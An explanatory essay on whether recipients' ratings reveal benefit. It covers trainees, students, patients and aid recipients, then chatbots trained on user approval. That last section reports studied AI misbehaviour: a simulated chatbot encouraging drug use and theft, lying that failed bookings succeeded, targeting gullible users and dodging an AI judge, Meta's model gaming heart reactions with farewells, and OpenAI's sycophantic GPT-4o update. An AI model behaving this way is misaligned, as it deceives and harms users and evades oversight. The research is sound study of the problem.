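The trainees weren't answering at random. Their verdicts went with how much service they had received, how well they were doing afterwards, and how much their situation had improved since before the course. These are sensible things to go by, but they can mislead. Take two invented trainees:

| | Weekly pay before | Weekly pay after | Pay without the course | Gain the trainee sees | Gain from the course |
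|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trainee | $200 | $350 | $330 | $150 | $20 |
| Second trainee | $400 | $420 | $350 | $20 | $70 |

The first trainee would presumably praise the course and the second would be indifferent to it, although the second gained more. People often apply for training just after losing a job, when their pay is likely to recover anyway, so the first trainee's mistake of crediting the course with the recovery may be common.

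The trainees gave their verdicts after the programme, so hindsight feedback would not have fixed the problem. After another year they would know more about their pay, but they still would not know what they would have earned without the course. However, experimental estimates for small groups are imprecise, which can hide a weak relation between verdicts and measured benefit. The finding is good evidence against using trainees' verdicts in place of an experiment, but it does not prove that the verdicts are uninformative.

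### Students rating a course too early

A student who fills in an end-of-term evaluation is rating a service meant to benefit her. She knows whether the lectures were clear and the professor was kind, but she hasn't yet needed most of what she learned. If the course was introductory calculus, she will need it later, in engineering or physics.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied this at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and makes the follow-on courses compulsory. If students could choose their professors, the ablest might all pick the same one, who would then look like a brilliant teacher. Students whom a professor taught badly might also avoid the subject later if the follow-on courses were optional, so their poor results would never appear.

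An earlier version of Carrell and West's *Does Professor Quality Matter?* reports that professors with better evaluations had students who did better in the current course, but that evaluations were poor predictors of how those students did in later courses. The published abstract makes the stronger claim that professors who are best at raising results in their own course teach in ways that improve their evaluations and harm their students' later results. The data covered more than 10,000 students, according to the physicist Chad Orzel in *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated*.

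The harm was modest. Orzel describes the correlation between a professor's effect on the first course and on the next one as small and negative. The pattern also fits Carrell and West's finding that, in mathematics and science, students of senior and experienced professors did worse in the first course and better afterwards. Perhaps newer teachers kept closer to the exam while experienced ones taught more of the underlying ideas, which students find harder and value only later, if at all.

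Grades in the first course were misleading in the same direction as the evaluations. An administrator who distrusted student opinion and rewarded professors for exam results would have favoured much the same people. So replacing a rating with an outcome measure does not help if the outcome is also measured too early. Unlike the trainees, these students might have rated their professors more accurately if asked a year later, after taking the next course with students from other professors' sections.

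### Patients rating a prescription

Most coughs and colds are viral, so antibiotics rarely help. They can cause side effects, and unnecessary use encourages resistant bacteria, which can infect other people. A patient who gets a prescription may still feel that the doctor took the illness seriously.

*Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) examined 8,437 video visits for these infections with 85 doctors on an American telemedicine service between 2013 and 2016. According to the trade site HealthExec, 66.1% of the visits ended with an antibiotic, 15.5% with some other medicine and 18.3% with no prescription. Healthcare Dive reports that 91% of patients prescribed an antibiotic gave the visit the highest marks, compared with 86% of those prescribed another medicine and 72% of those prescribed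 nothing.

The difference in ratings between patients who received another medicine and those who received nothing was therefore about three-quarters as large as the difference between antibiotics and nothing. Patients seem to have rewarded doctors more for giving them something than for giving them an antibiotic in particular. The study did not assign treatments at random, so patients who received antibiotics may have differed in other ways, such as being sicker. But a doctor who noticed the pattern would have a reason to prescribe, whatever its cause.

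*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* cites surveys in which doctors name fear of a poor rating as one reason for overprescribing, and adds that patient ratings affect some doctors' financial incentives. The paper also retests the earlier finding in a practice that was actively trying to reduce antibiotic use. Adults with colds and similar infections were again more likely to give five stars after receiving a prescription, whether or not it was for an antibiotic. They were also more likely to do so after a longer visit.

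Other evidence goes against a simple trade-off between good medicine and good ratings. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) reports that, in the children's visits the same Cleveland Clinic team studied next, paediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors and still had 50% higher odds of a five-star rating. When the doctor did not prescribe an antibiotic, each additional six seconds of the visit was associated with 3% higher odds of five stars, which compounds to about a third over a full minute. Visit length made no difference when the doctor prescribed one. Doctors may therefore be able to earn a high rating either by taking time to explain or, more quickly, by prescribing.

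*Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* followed outpatients with an acute cough in several countries and found no difference in satisfaction between those who received antibiotics and those who did not. Among patients who had hoped for antibiotics, however, the odds of being satisfied were less than half as high for those who went without. A small evaluation, *Patient and Provider Perspectives on Pediatric Telemedicine During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, also found that parents were equally satisfied whether or not their child received an antibiotic, perhaps because they were seeing the child's usual doctor. Only two of its telemedicine visits involved an antibiotic, though, so it provides little evidence about video visits.

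All this suggests the conflict is real but limited to certain patients and settings. It also differs from the problem with parents and students, because the people who will be exposed to the resistant bacteria never rate the visit.

### Specific and general questions

In the spring of 2015, low-income parents of four-year-olds in Louisiana answered general and specific questions about their children's preschools. Trained observers had visited each classroom about four times that year, and researchers had tested a sample of the children in autumn and spring to measure how much they had learned. About 69% of the 636 parents were very satisfied, but the observers' scores, the children's progress, class size, teachers' qualifications, opening hours and several other features together explained only 3% of the variation in satisfaction.

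Asking parents about specific features did not fix this. Parents were no more likely to agree strongly that a teacher was warm if observers had scored that teacher well. Their ratings matched cost better, as parents were 11 percentage points less likely to agree strongly that the preschool was affordable where some families had to pay fees. When parents picked the two features they liked most, they chose convenience more often at preschools with longer hours. Parents experience the fees and closing times directly, but they see little of how a teacher behaves during the day. These individual results deserve some caution, because the researchers made 112 comparisons between the specific ratings and the preschools' features, and the six significant results are about as many as chance alone would produce.

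Parents' ratings tracked observers' ratings more closely in Mocan's study than in the Louisiana study, perhaps partly because of how the questions were worded. Mocan's survey spelled out what each item meant. For naps, it listed close supervision, suitable timing for each child, hygiene and help with falling asleep. Parents in Louisiana rated how far they agreed with short statements, and more than 90% chose one of the top two answers for each statement. Most of the Louisiana preschools were also free and closely regulated, so parents may have had less variation to notice.

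A coarse rating question can miss a difference that a finer one would detect. In the study of patients with a cough, 95% said they were satisfied, which left little room for antibiotics to make a difference. Clinicians correctly judged whether a patient was satisfied 89% of the time, but this was barely better than chance; assuming that every patient was satisfied would have been more accurate. The telemedicine study used a stricter measure, whether patients gave the highest marks, and found a difference of 19 percentage points. A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is about as coarse as a rating can be, and it does not show which part of the answer the user liked.

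Questions about events the rater witnessed are probably the most dependable. A patient can report whether the doctor explained why an antibiotic would not help, and his answer should depend less on whether he got what he came for. It would also measure something patients value, since the review *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care* links information and reassurance to high satisfaction. A parent can say whether anyone told her how long her child slept, even if she can't judge how well staff supervised the nap. Offering "don't know" as an answer, as Mocan's survey did, helps to identify questions that raters cannot answer, although many parents who chose a number still chose one that was too high.

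Careful wording of a survey question can't supply facts that the rater never had. A patient can't report how much resistance his prescription caused, and a trainee can't report what she would have earned without the course. A survey can ask whether the explanation took place or whether the trainee finished the course, but someone still has to find out by other means whether these things lead to less resistance or higher pay.

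## What do ratings show in aid, where donors pay and recipients live with the result?

A mother who takes her child to an aid-funded clinic in Uganda can report how long they waited and whether the nurse listened. The clinic's donors live thousands of miles away and will probably never meet her. Donors and recipients can both rate aid, but their ratings go wrong for different reasons.

### From taxpayer to patient

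Taxpayers in rich countries fund most public aid. Each government divides its aid budget between its own agency and international bodies such as the World Bank. The agency agrees on a project with the recipient country's government and pays a contractor or charity to run it. The contractor or charity pays local staff, who treat patients or drill wells. A private donation usually skips the early steps, but it still passes through a charity and its staff.

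Taxpayers depend on this chain for information about results, and each organisation in it reports to whoever funds it. The easiest things to report are the organisation's own activities, such as money spent, nurses trained and wells drilled. It is harder to find out whether the trained nurses treat patients better a year later, and the organisation might lose its next contract if the answer is disappointing. So even if every report is accurate, taxpayers may not learn whether the aid helped patients.

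*The Institutional Economics of Foreign Aid* (Martens et al., 2002) calls this separation between those who pay and those who live with the result a broken feedback loop. A review from the Independent Institute explains that an aid agency answers both to the politicians who approve its budget and to the taxpayers who supply it, and they may want different things. Contractors and the recipient government have aims of their own. Any public organisation has some of these problems, but the broken loop makes them worse in aid.

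In *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, the economist Jakob Svensson describes aid officials as well trained and committed to development, but working under incentives that offer little or no reward for a programme's impact. So many people share responsibility for a project that nobody is really accountable for how it turns out.

Patients treated with foreign aid can't vote out the government that funds their care, because they vote in a different country from the taxpayers. Taxes also fund a town's schools, but angry parents can vote out the council because the taxpayers, parents and voters are largely the same people. Like the hungry children in Hansmann's example of contract failure, aid patients also have no payment to withhold.

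A patient can sometimes go elsewhere. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) reports a survey of households near government health centres in Uganda, conducted before a trial. Of the households that had needed treatment in the past year, 45% went to the government centre and 17% to a private or charity-run clinic. Another 32% saw a traditional healer or treated themselves. But government centres are supposed to be free, so they lose no fees when a patient leaves.

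Ugandan patients can vote, but this gives them little influence over the clinic. In a 2015 poll, only 14% of Ugandans thought that members of parliament or local councillors often or always tried their best to listen to people like them. Patients also have trouble knowing whom to blame. If a clinic has no medicine, the staff may have ordered it late or sold it privately, or the government may never have sent it. In the survey by Raffler and colleagues, 88% of households named health workers selling drugs on the side as an important cause of poor service, but a patient can't tell whether that is why her medicine is missing.

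### What donors reward

Donors rate a charity by choosing whether to give again. In *The Effect of Effectiveness*, Karlan and Wood (2017) tested whether evidence that a charity's work succeeds raises that rating, using letters from the charity Freedom from Hunger to its past donors. Every letter included a story about one person the charity had helped. Some added that independent researchers had measured the charity's impact with a randomised evaluation, "the methodology routinely used in medicine".

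Other donors instead received a paragraph about a woman called Rita, whose "five hungry children and a small plot of mango trees" would not count as collateral for a loan. *The effect of effectiveness information on charitable giving* quotes both versions.

On average, reading about the scientific evidence changed neither how likely people were to give nor how much they gave. But people who had given large amounts before became more likely to give, and gave more, while those who had given small amounts became less likely to give.

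Karlan and Wood suggest that there are two types of donor. Some give because they want to help, so evidence that the money works encourages them. Others give for the "warm glow" of having given, which analysis spoils. J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment* similarly suggests that the analytical message may have distracted smaller donors from the emotional one. But the evidence also replaced a moving paragraph about Rita, so a simpler possibility is that small donors were reacting to the loss of that paragraph, not to the evidence.

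Either way, a charity that depends on many small gifts could lose income by telling its donors that its programmes work. The letters also contained only good news. A charity that pays for an evaluation risks a bad result, and if a good result doesn't raise donations on average, the income from its mailings gives it little reason to find out whether its programmes work.

Donors can also admire a project that its users dislike. The PlayPump was a children's roundabout that pumped groundwater into a tank as it turned, and in the 2000s it attracted large grants from American public and private funders. It photographed well, with children playing and clean water coming out of a tap. But villages also needed water when the children were at school or tired of the roundabout, and in some places women ended up pushing it themselves. Some of them preferred the ordinary hand pump it had replaced.

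### Why recipients give high ratings

Recipients tend to say that nearly everything is fine when asked, even though they may know what is wrong, as the women who pushed the roundabout did. In one Nigerian survey described in the World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them*, interviewers read patients 20 positive statements about their visit to a clinic. Even the least popular statement, that the cost of travelling there was reasonable, got 90% agreement. Satisfaction was high even at clinics without electricity, essential equipment or medicines.

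Courtesy bias is the tendency to give the answer that will please the person asking. A patient may not want to criticise a nurse who was kind to her, or may mistake the interviewer for the nurse's colleague. *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)*, a recent study of Syrians who use mental health services, notes that people who depend on a few available services may also hold back criticism for fear of losing their care. It adds that people in humanitarian settings often expect little, because earlier services treated them badly. Such a patient could be sincerely satisfied with mediocre treatment, so a promise of confidentiality would not change her answer.

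Fear of losing care is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Measurement, determinants and outcomes of maternal care satisfaction in Nigeria*, a 2025 review, notes that mothers also report high satisfaction in rich countries with better hospitals. It still treats the Nigerian scores as doubtful, partly because interviewers conducted most of the surveys, which may have made mothers less candid.

Dunsch, Evans and colleagues, in *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys* (2018), measured how much the wording of questions affects patients' ratings. They asked more than 2,200 patients in Nigeria to agree or disagree with statements about their clinic, randomly varying whether a patient heard, for example, that the clinic was clean or that it was dirty. Answers were favourable 95% of the time when the statements were positive and 87% of the time when they were negative. The largest difference concerned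 laboratory fees, which 88% of patients agreed were reasonable, while only 69% disagreed that they were too expensive.

An eight-point drop more than doubles the share of unfavourable answers, from 5% to 13%. If a clinic uses the survey to find out what to fix, the wording therefore has a large effect on how many problems the clinic appears to have.

The 87% figure may be too low. Suppose 8% of patients agree with whatever they hear and everyone else answers honestly. The 8% count as satisfied when the statement is positive and as dissatisfied when it is negative, which accounts for the whole gap. Among the honest patients, the satisfied share is then 87/92, or about 95%. Under this assumption, the negative wording understates satisfaction, and patients are as satisfied as the positive wording suggests.

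The experiment also can't detect courtesy bias, because a patient who wants to please the staff will agree that the clinic is clean and disagree that it is dirty. Changing where and when the interview happens is a better test. In Paraguay, according to the World Bank article, satisfaction was 40% lower when interviewers asked patients at home a few days after the visit. Patients may have felt freer to complain at home, but the drop could also partly reflect the extra days they had to see whether the treatment worked.

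The Ugandan households that Raffler and colleagues interviewed also gave lower ratings than the Nigerian patients, who answered just after their visits. About 68% were satisfied with the care at their most recent visit, and 46% thought the health centre's services were of high quality, but 90% said that the person who examined them had listened. When the researchers made surprise visits to the same centres, they found 29% of the staff present, so patients can feel listened to even when most of the staff are absent.

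Patients' high ratings also mostly failed to reflect improvements at the clinics. The wording experiment took place within a larger trial in 80 Nigerian clinics, where advisers helped some of the staff identify problems and set goals for fixing them. Clinics that received the most support improved by about 1.5 standard deviations on an index of 58 practices, such as keeping patient records and separating medical waste. Patients rated eight aspects of their visits, but only the cleanliness rating rose detectably, from 89% to about 93%. Patients could not see most of the changes, and several ratings had little room to rise because scores at the other clinics were already between 81% and 98%.

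Ratings reflect some differences in quality. Nigerian patients were slightly more satisfied at clinics where the staff were better at diagnosing hypothetical cases. In Paraguay, doctors who made more effort had more satisfied patients. But when researchers compared patients of the same doctor, those who received more effort were no more satisfied. Patients may have been responding to something else about the doctors who made more effort, such as a pleasant manner.

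*Measuring Quality of Maternal, Neonatal, Child, Reproductive Health and Nutrition Care* describes two attempts to get more candid answers in exit interviews. In Malawi, patients could answer a computer's recorded questions in private, and in both Malawi and Mali, interviewers asked patients to express their satisfaction in chickens, a locally familiar measure of value. Neither method seemed to improve the answers to broad questions about satisfaction. Questions about what patients knew and what they had understood of the advice they received were more useful.

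### Whether recipients know what a grant did

A candid recipient may still not know how she would have fared without the aid, just as the American job trainees did not know how they would have fared without their training. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2018) asked about this missing comparison in a survey of entrants to a Nigerian business-plan competition, whose winners received an average of $50,000 each.

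McKenzie asked winners to imagine that they had lost, and losers to imagine that they had won. Each estimated the percentage chance that they would be running a firm, how many employees they would have, and their monthly sales. Because the competition was also an experiment, the winners' actual results indicate how similar losers would have done if they had won, and the losers' results do the same for the winners.

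The losers estimated fairly accurately how much the prize would have raised their chances of running a firm, but this may have been an easy question, since the prize raised those chances almost as far as they could go. The losers greatly overestimated how much bigger the prize would have made their firms. The winners overestimated its effect on their firms' survival and growth. The answers also did not show which groups of entrants had benefited most, so a funder could not have used the answers to decide whom to support next time.

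Recipients sometimes do better. Jakiela and her co-authors studied cash grants and training for unemployed young people in Africa, and found that participants had remarkably accurate beliefs about how the programmes affected the kind of work they did. Perhaps it is easier to judge whether a grant led someone to start a business than how much it increased their sales, which also depend on customers, competitors and luck. Participants may also know people who applied and got nothing, and see what work those people do.

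### Two Ugandan trials

Even imperfect feedback could be useful if it prompts a clinic to improve. This idea was popular with funders by the early 2000s. Raffler and colleagues cite an estimate that the World Bank invested $85 billion in programmes that relied on information and community involvement to improve public services.

Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson's *Power to the People* (2009) is the best-known test of the idea. In rural Uganda, facilitators gave communities report cards on their local clinic and helped residents and staff agree on improvements. Deaths among children under five fell by 33%, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Bottom-Up Monitoring of Healthcare Providers in Uganda*. Infants weighed more, more children were vaccinated, and staff missed less work.

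A summary by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, gives figures from a 2007 version of the paper. In the first year, the child death rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in treatment communities, and use of outpatient services was 16% higher. If the sample was representative, the lower death rate would mean about 550 deaths averted. These are very large effects for a programme that consisted mainly of report cards and meetings.

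Raffler and colleagues copied the programme as closely as they could and tested it from 2014 on a larger scale, with 187 health centres and 7,288 households. Their report cards combined residents' ratings of the local centre with data on how much people used it, and compared most of the results with the district average. About 100 residents attended the typical community meeting. Staff met separately, and then about 50 residents and four staff members met to agree on a plan. The facilitators returned every six months to check progress.

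Twenty months after the programme began, patients were 0.077 standard deviations more satisfied. If satisfaction followed a bell curve, the average patient in the programme would be more satisfied than about 53% of patients outside it. Treatment quality improved by 0.070 standard deviations. Patients were slightly more likely to receive a clear explanation of their diagnosis, and health centres were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important medicines.

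Child mortality did not fall detectably. The 95% confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 0.026 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect. A funder who checked only the satisfaction survey would have seen a modest success and might have assumed the children were healthier too.

Raffler and colleagues think that patients may have been responding to how staff treated them rather than to any change in their health. They also consider whether people simply liked being consulted. Midway through the trial, fewer than 20% of households interviewed in the programme's villages had heard of the meetings, which is some evidence against this second explanation. But the average rise in satisfaction was so small that a pleased minority could have produced it.

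Recipients' feedback also seems unlikely to have improved the service by putting pressure on staff. Residents did not monitor their health centre more, and staff did not report feeling more pressure from them. But the effect on treatment quality was almost twice as large where local government officials, who can discipline health workers as residents cannot, attended the meetings. This comparison is weaker than the main results because the officials' attendance was not random and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

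### Why the trials disagree

Raffler and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how dangerous childhood was when each programme began. Between 2004 and 2014, the death rate for Ugandan children under five fell from 117 to 59 per 1,000 births. They compare six tests of similar programmes:

| Country and start of programme | Child deaths per 1,000 births beforehand | More use of clinics | Better treatment | Fewer child deaths |
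|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2015 | 28 | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania, 2015 | 59 | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, 2014 | 59 | No | Yes | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India, 2016 | 78 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Uganda, 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone, 2012 | 145 | Yes | No | Yes |

The two Indian results are unclear because the paper's text and table describe them differently. The other rows fit the explanation fairly well. Clinic use rose in the places where more children were dying, and this increase may explain more of the benefit than better treatment does. In Sierra Leone, deaths fell although treatment did not measurably improve. If many sick children never see a nurse, a programme can save lives just by getting parents to bring them in.

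The later Ugandan trial offers some support for this. Child mortality fell and clinic use rose in the roughly two-fifths of areas where surveyed families had lost young children before the programme. The researchers treat this finding as suggestive because they had planned to examine areas whose mortality was close to that in the 2009 study, and added other cut-offs later. The six countries and periods also differ in many ways besides mortality.

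Measurement may also have played a part. The 2009 study relied mainly on counting recent deaths. Raffler and colleagues collected the month of each child's birth and death, and when they asked families again, they found that many children reported to have died in the past year had died much earlier. Such mistakes make a mortality estimate less reliable, but if they were equally common in both groups, they would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. They are therefore not a good reason to dismiss the earlier result.

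Who chooses the questions may matter as well. Raffler and colleagues list a trial in Ugandan schools by Barr, Mugisha, Serneels and Zeitlin (2012) among the more promising studies. Some communities monitored their school with a standard scorecard, and others chose their own indicators. Test scores rose where communities chose the indicators, but did not clearly rise where they used the standard ones. Parents and teachers may have picked problems they could see and act on. They may also have worked harder on a plan they had made themselves, in which case giving the same indicators to another school would not help much.

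### Results and priorities

Choosing an indicator takes different knowledge from rating a result. A mother may not know whether a programme lowered her child's risk of dying, since the child would probably have survived anyway. But she can still say how much she cares about that risk compared with, for example, a higher income or a shorter wait, and she is a better source on her own priorities than the donor or the agency.

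In 2019, the research organisation IDinsight asked low-income households in Kenya and Ghana how they valued saving lives compared with raising incomes. It did so for GiveWell, which has to make this comparison when it recommends charities to donors. The households generally placed more value on saving lives, especially those of young children, than GiveWell had assumed. The choices were hypothetical, and courtesy or a confusing question could also distort the answers, but respondents did not have to guess what would have happened without a programme.

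A funder could use these priorities to decide what to measure, and then measure it without relying on recipients' opinions. If the Ugandan parents in the later trial had similar priorities, they would care far more that child deaths did not detectably fall than that their own satisfaction ratings rose slightly.

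## What happens when an AI model is trained on approval?

Staff at the Ugandan health centres could ignore the pat
ients' ratings they received on a report card. But when a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, each round of training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common, whether or not anyone asks why users liked them. Williams and colleagues simulated the effects of this kind of training. Meta and OpenAI have since described what happened when they trained on real users' reactions.

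### A chatbot and its simulated users

The simulation started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked with users played by a second language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They trained the chatbot on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, then repeated the process with the new version until the ratings stopped rising.

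| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, table or room, which the booking tool then fails to make | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | Doubts about trying something risky for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
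| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinions | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit is thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy and replacing it when she wins. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices. The pharmacist, who wanted permission, gives the rating. Her employer and the patients who need the medicine have no part in the conversation.

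In the booking setting, users gave low ratings to replies that admitted an error, so the chatbot mostly stopped admitting errors. Instead, it sometimes claimed that the booking had gone through, asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather, or kept asking for details as if the tool had never failed. Another training method, which only imitated the best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly, so the choice of method does not seem to be the cause.

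Some users would probably not reward encouragement to drink, since many people would rather hear a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Notes attached to each conversation, similar to a commercial chatbot's memory, described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Only the gullible or dependent users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they were just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

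Treating the two kinds of user differently earns higher ratings than treating them alike, so training favours it if the chatbot can tell them apart, and almost any clue is enough for that. In one variation, half the users were susceptible and the notes differed only in favourite colour, with susceptible users preferring red and the others blue. The chatbot learned this distinction faster than the one about gullibility. In another variation, both kinds of user opened with the same message, and the only clues came later in the conversation. The chatbot made more mistakes, giving harmful replies in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

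A company could easily overlook such behaviour. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests did not help much either. Williams and colleagues ran their chatbots through public tests of toxic language and sycophancy. The sycophancy tests check, for example, whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. Training often did not change the scores, even when every simulated user in training was susceptible. When 2% were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model.

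### Why the safeguards helped only in part

The first safeguard was to mix ordinary safety data, taken from public collections of harmless answers that people had preferred to harmful ones, into every round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, the therapy chatbot remained nearly as harmful. Perhaps the safety examples differed so much from the therapy conversations that the model could learn to be careful in one and encouraging in the other. The safety data did improve scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working.

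The second safeguard was an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best and none was reliable.

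In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained, presumably because even slightly too encouraging replies teach a model to encourage. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see the booking tool's messages and that hiding an error was deception. The judge had become a second rater, and training produced replies that satisfied both it and the user. The booking chatbot, for example, stopped claiming false successes and instead became better at talking users out of their trips, which was harder for the judge to recognise.

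Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable check on its behavior. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, the reasoning included a plan to tell a man three days off methamphetamine that a small dose would help him keep his job. It also mentioned validating his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". However, the instructions put unusual emphasis on explaining motives, and the reasoning a model writes may not be what produced its answer.

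### How far the simulation carries over to real users

Llama-3-8B is far less capable than the models behind current chatbots. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, but even the largest, with 27 billion parameters, is small by today's standards. In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B also played the users, so the chatbot may have learned to get high ratings from Llama more than from people.

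Parts of the set-up are also unrealistic. The booking tool failed every time, and in the advice setting, simulated users who took the risky step then had a good experience, which raised their ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, without claiming to know how common it is. That is a fair defence of the targeting result, which requires only a small minority of real users to resemble the simulated ones. It is a weaker defence of the more extreme examples, because a commercial developer would normally train on other signals at the same time.

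There is some evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which training on annotators' judgements made models better at misleading those annotators about factual and coding questions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reported experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India, measuring how often models used manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and decisions changed. These experiments do not isolate the effect of training on ratings, but a developer could use the same measures before and after such training.

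The company reports confirm that training a chatbot on real users' approval can change its behaviour in ways the developer did not want. The reports describe milder changes than those in the simulation, and do not establish whether the chatbots treated vulnerable users differently.

### Meta's love reactions

People who use the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to react with a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues used these hearts to train a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so they first trained a smaller reward model to predict how likely a message was to get one. They trained it on a million conversations, a tenth of which had ended in a heart.

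Meta preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were more closely related to whether people came back. A new user whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and ten points is a huge difference for something that happens once in a thousand messages. Retention also shares some of the weaknesses of hearts, since people may come back for flattery.

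The reward model predicted users' reactions very well. Han and colleagues had it score replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end would help a company predict how users will react to a model before releasing it.

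This correlation is between predicted and actual hearts, so it isn't evidence that either is associated with benefit. Meta also had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, and a relation that holds before optimisation may not hold afterwards, as in the worked example of quality and flattery.

Han and colleagues then trained three new versions, each with a different weight on predicted hearts. Training for all three also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which relied on annotators' judgements. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

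| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The heaviest weight raised the rate of hearts by 28%, or 280 more per million messages. The smaller rise, 9.7%, is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every message as independent, although one user can leave many hearts.

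The right-hand column shows the reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way its designers did not intend. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The trained chatbots therefore said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the version with a weight of 0.1 answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The version with the heaviest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. This is causal Goodhart, because farewells result from good conversations and adding more of them does not make a conversation good.

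The less obvious changes matter more than early goodbyes, which are fairly harmless and easy to notice. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely send a heart after a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples from its training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety score instead. Safety still declined somewhat in both versions trained on hearts.

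A user who asks about a quarrel with his partner would fall under relationship support. He may well have given the new version more hearts, but the live test could not show whether its advice was better for him, let alone for his partner.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes involving the model's memory of past conversations, and the use of more recent data. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

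Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to examine sycophancy and had no test for it in its release process. The company decided to release the model based on the favourable numbers, despite the testers' impressions.

The user trial was a weak check on this change. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If training on thumbs ratings made the model more flattering, a trial that counts those ratings would tend to record the flattery as an improvement. The testers were more useful because they judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI had said it should.

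OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days was long enough for many conversations.

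It isn't clear how much of this was due to the thumbs data. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's longer follow-up was more cautious, saying that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately but that several may have contributed once combined. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a general effect. Neither statement reports a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs data, which OpenAI would need to isolate the data's effect.

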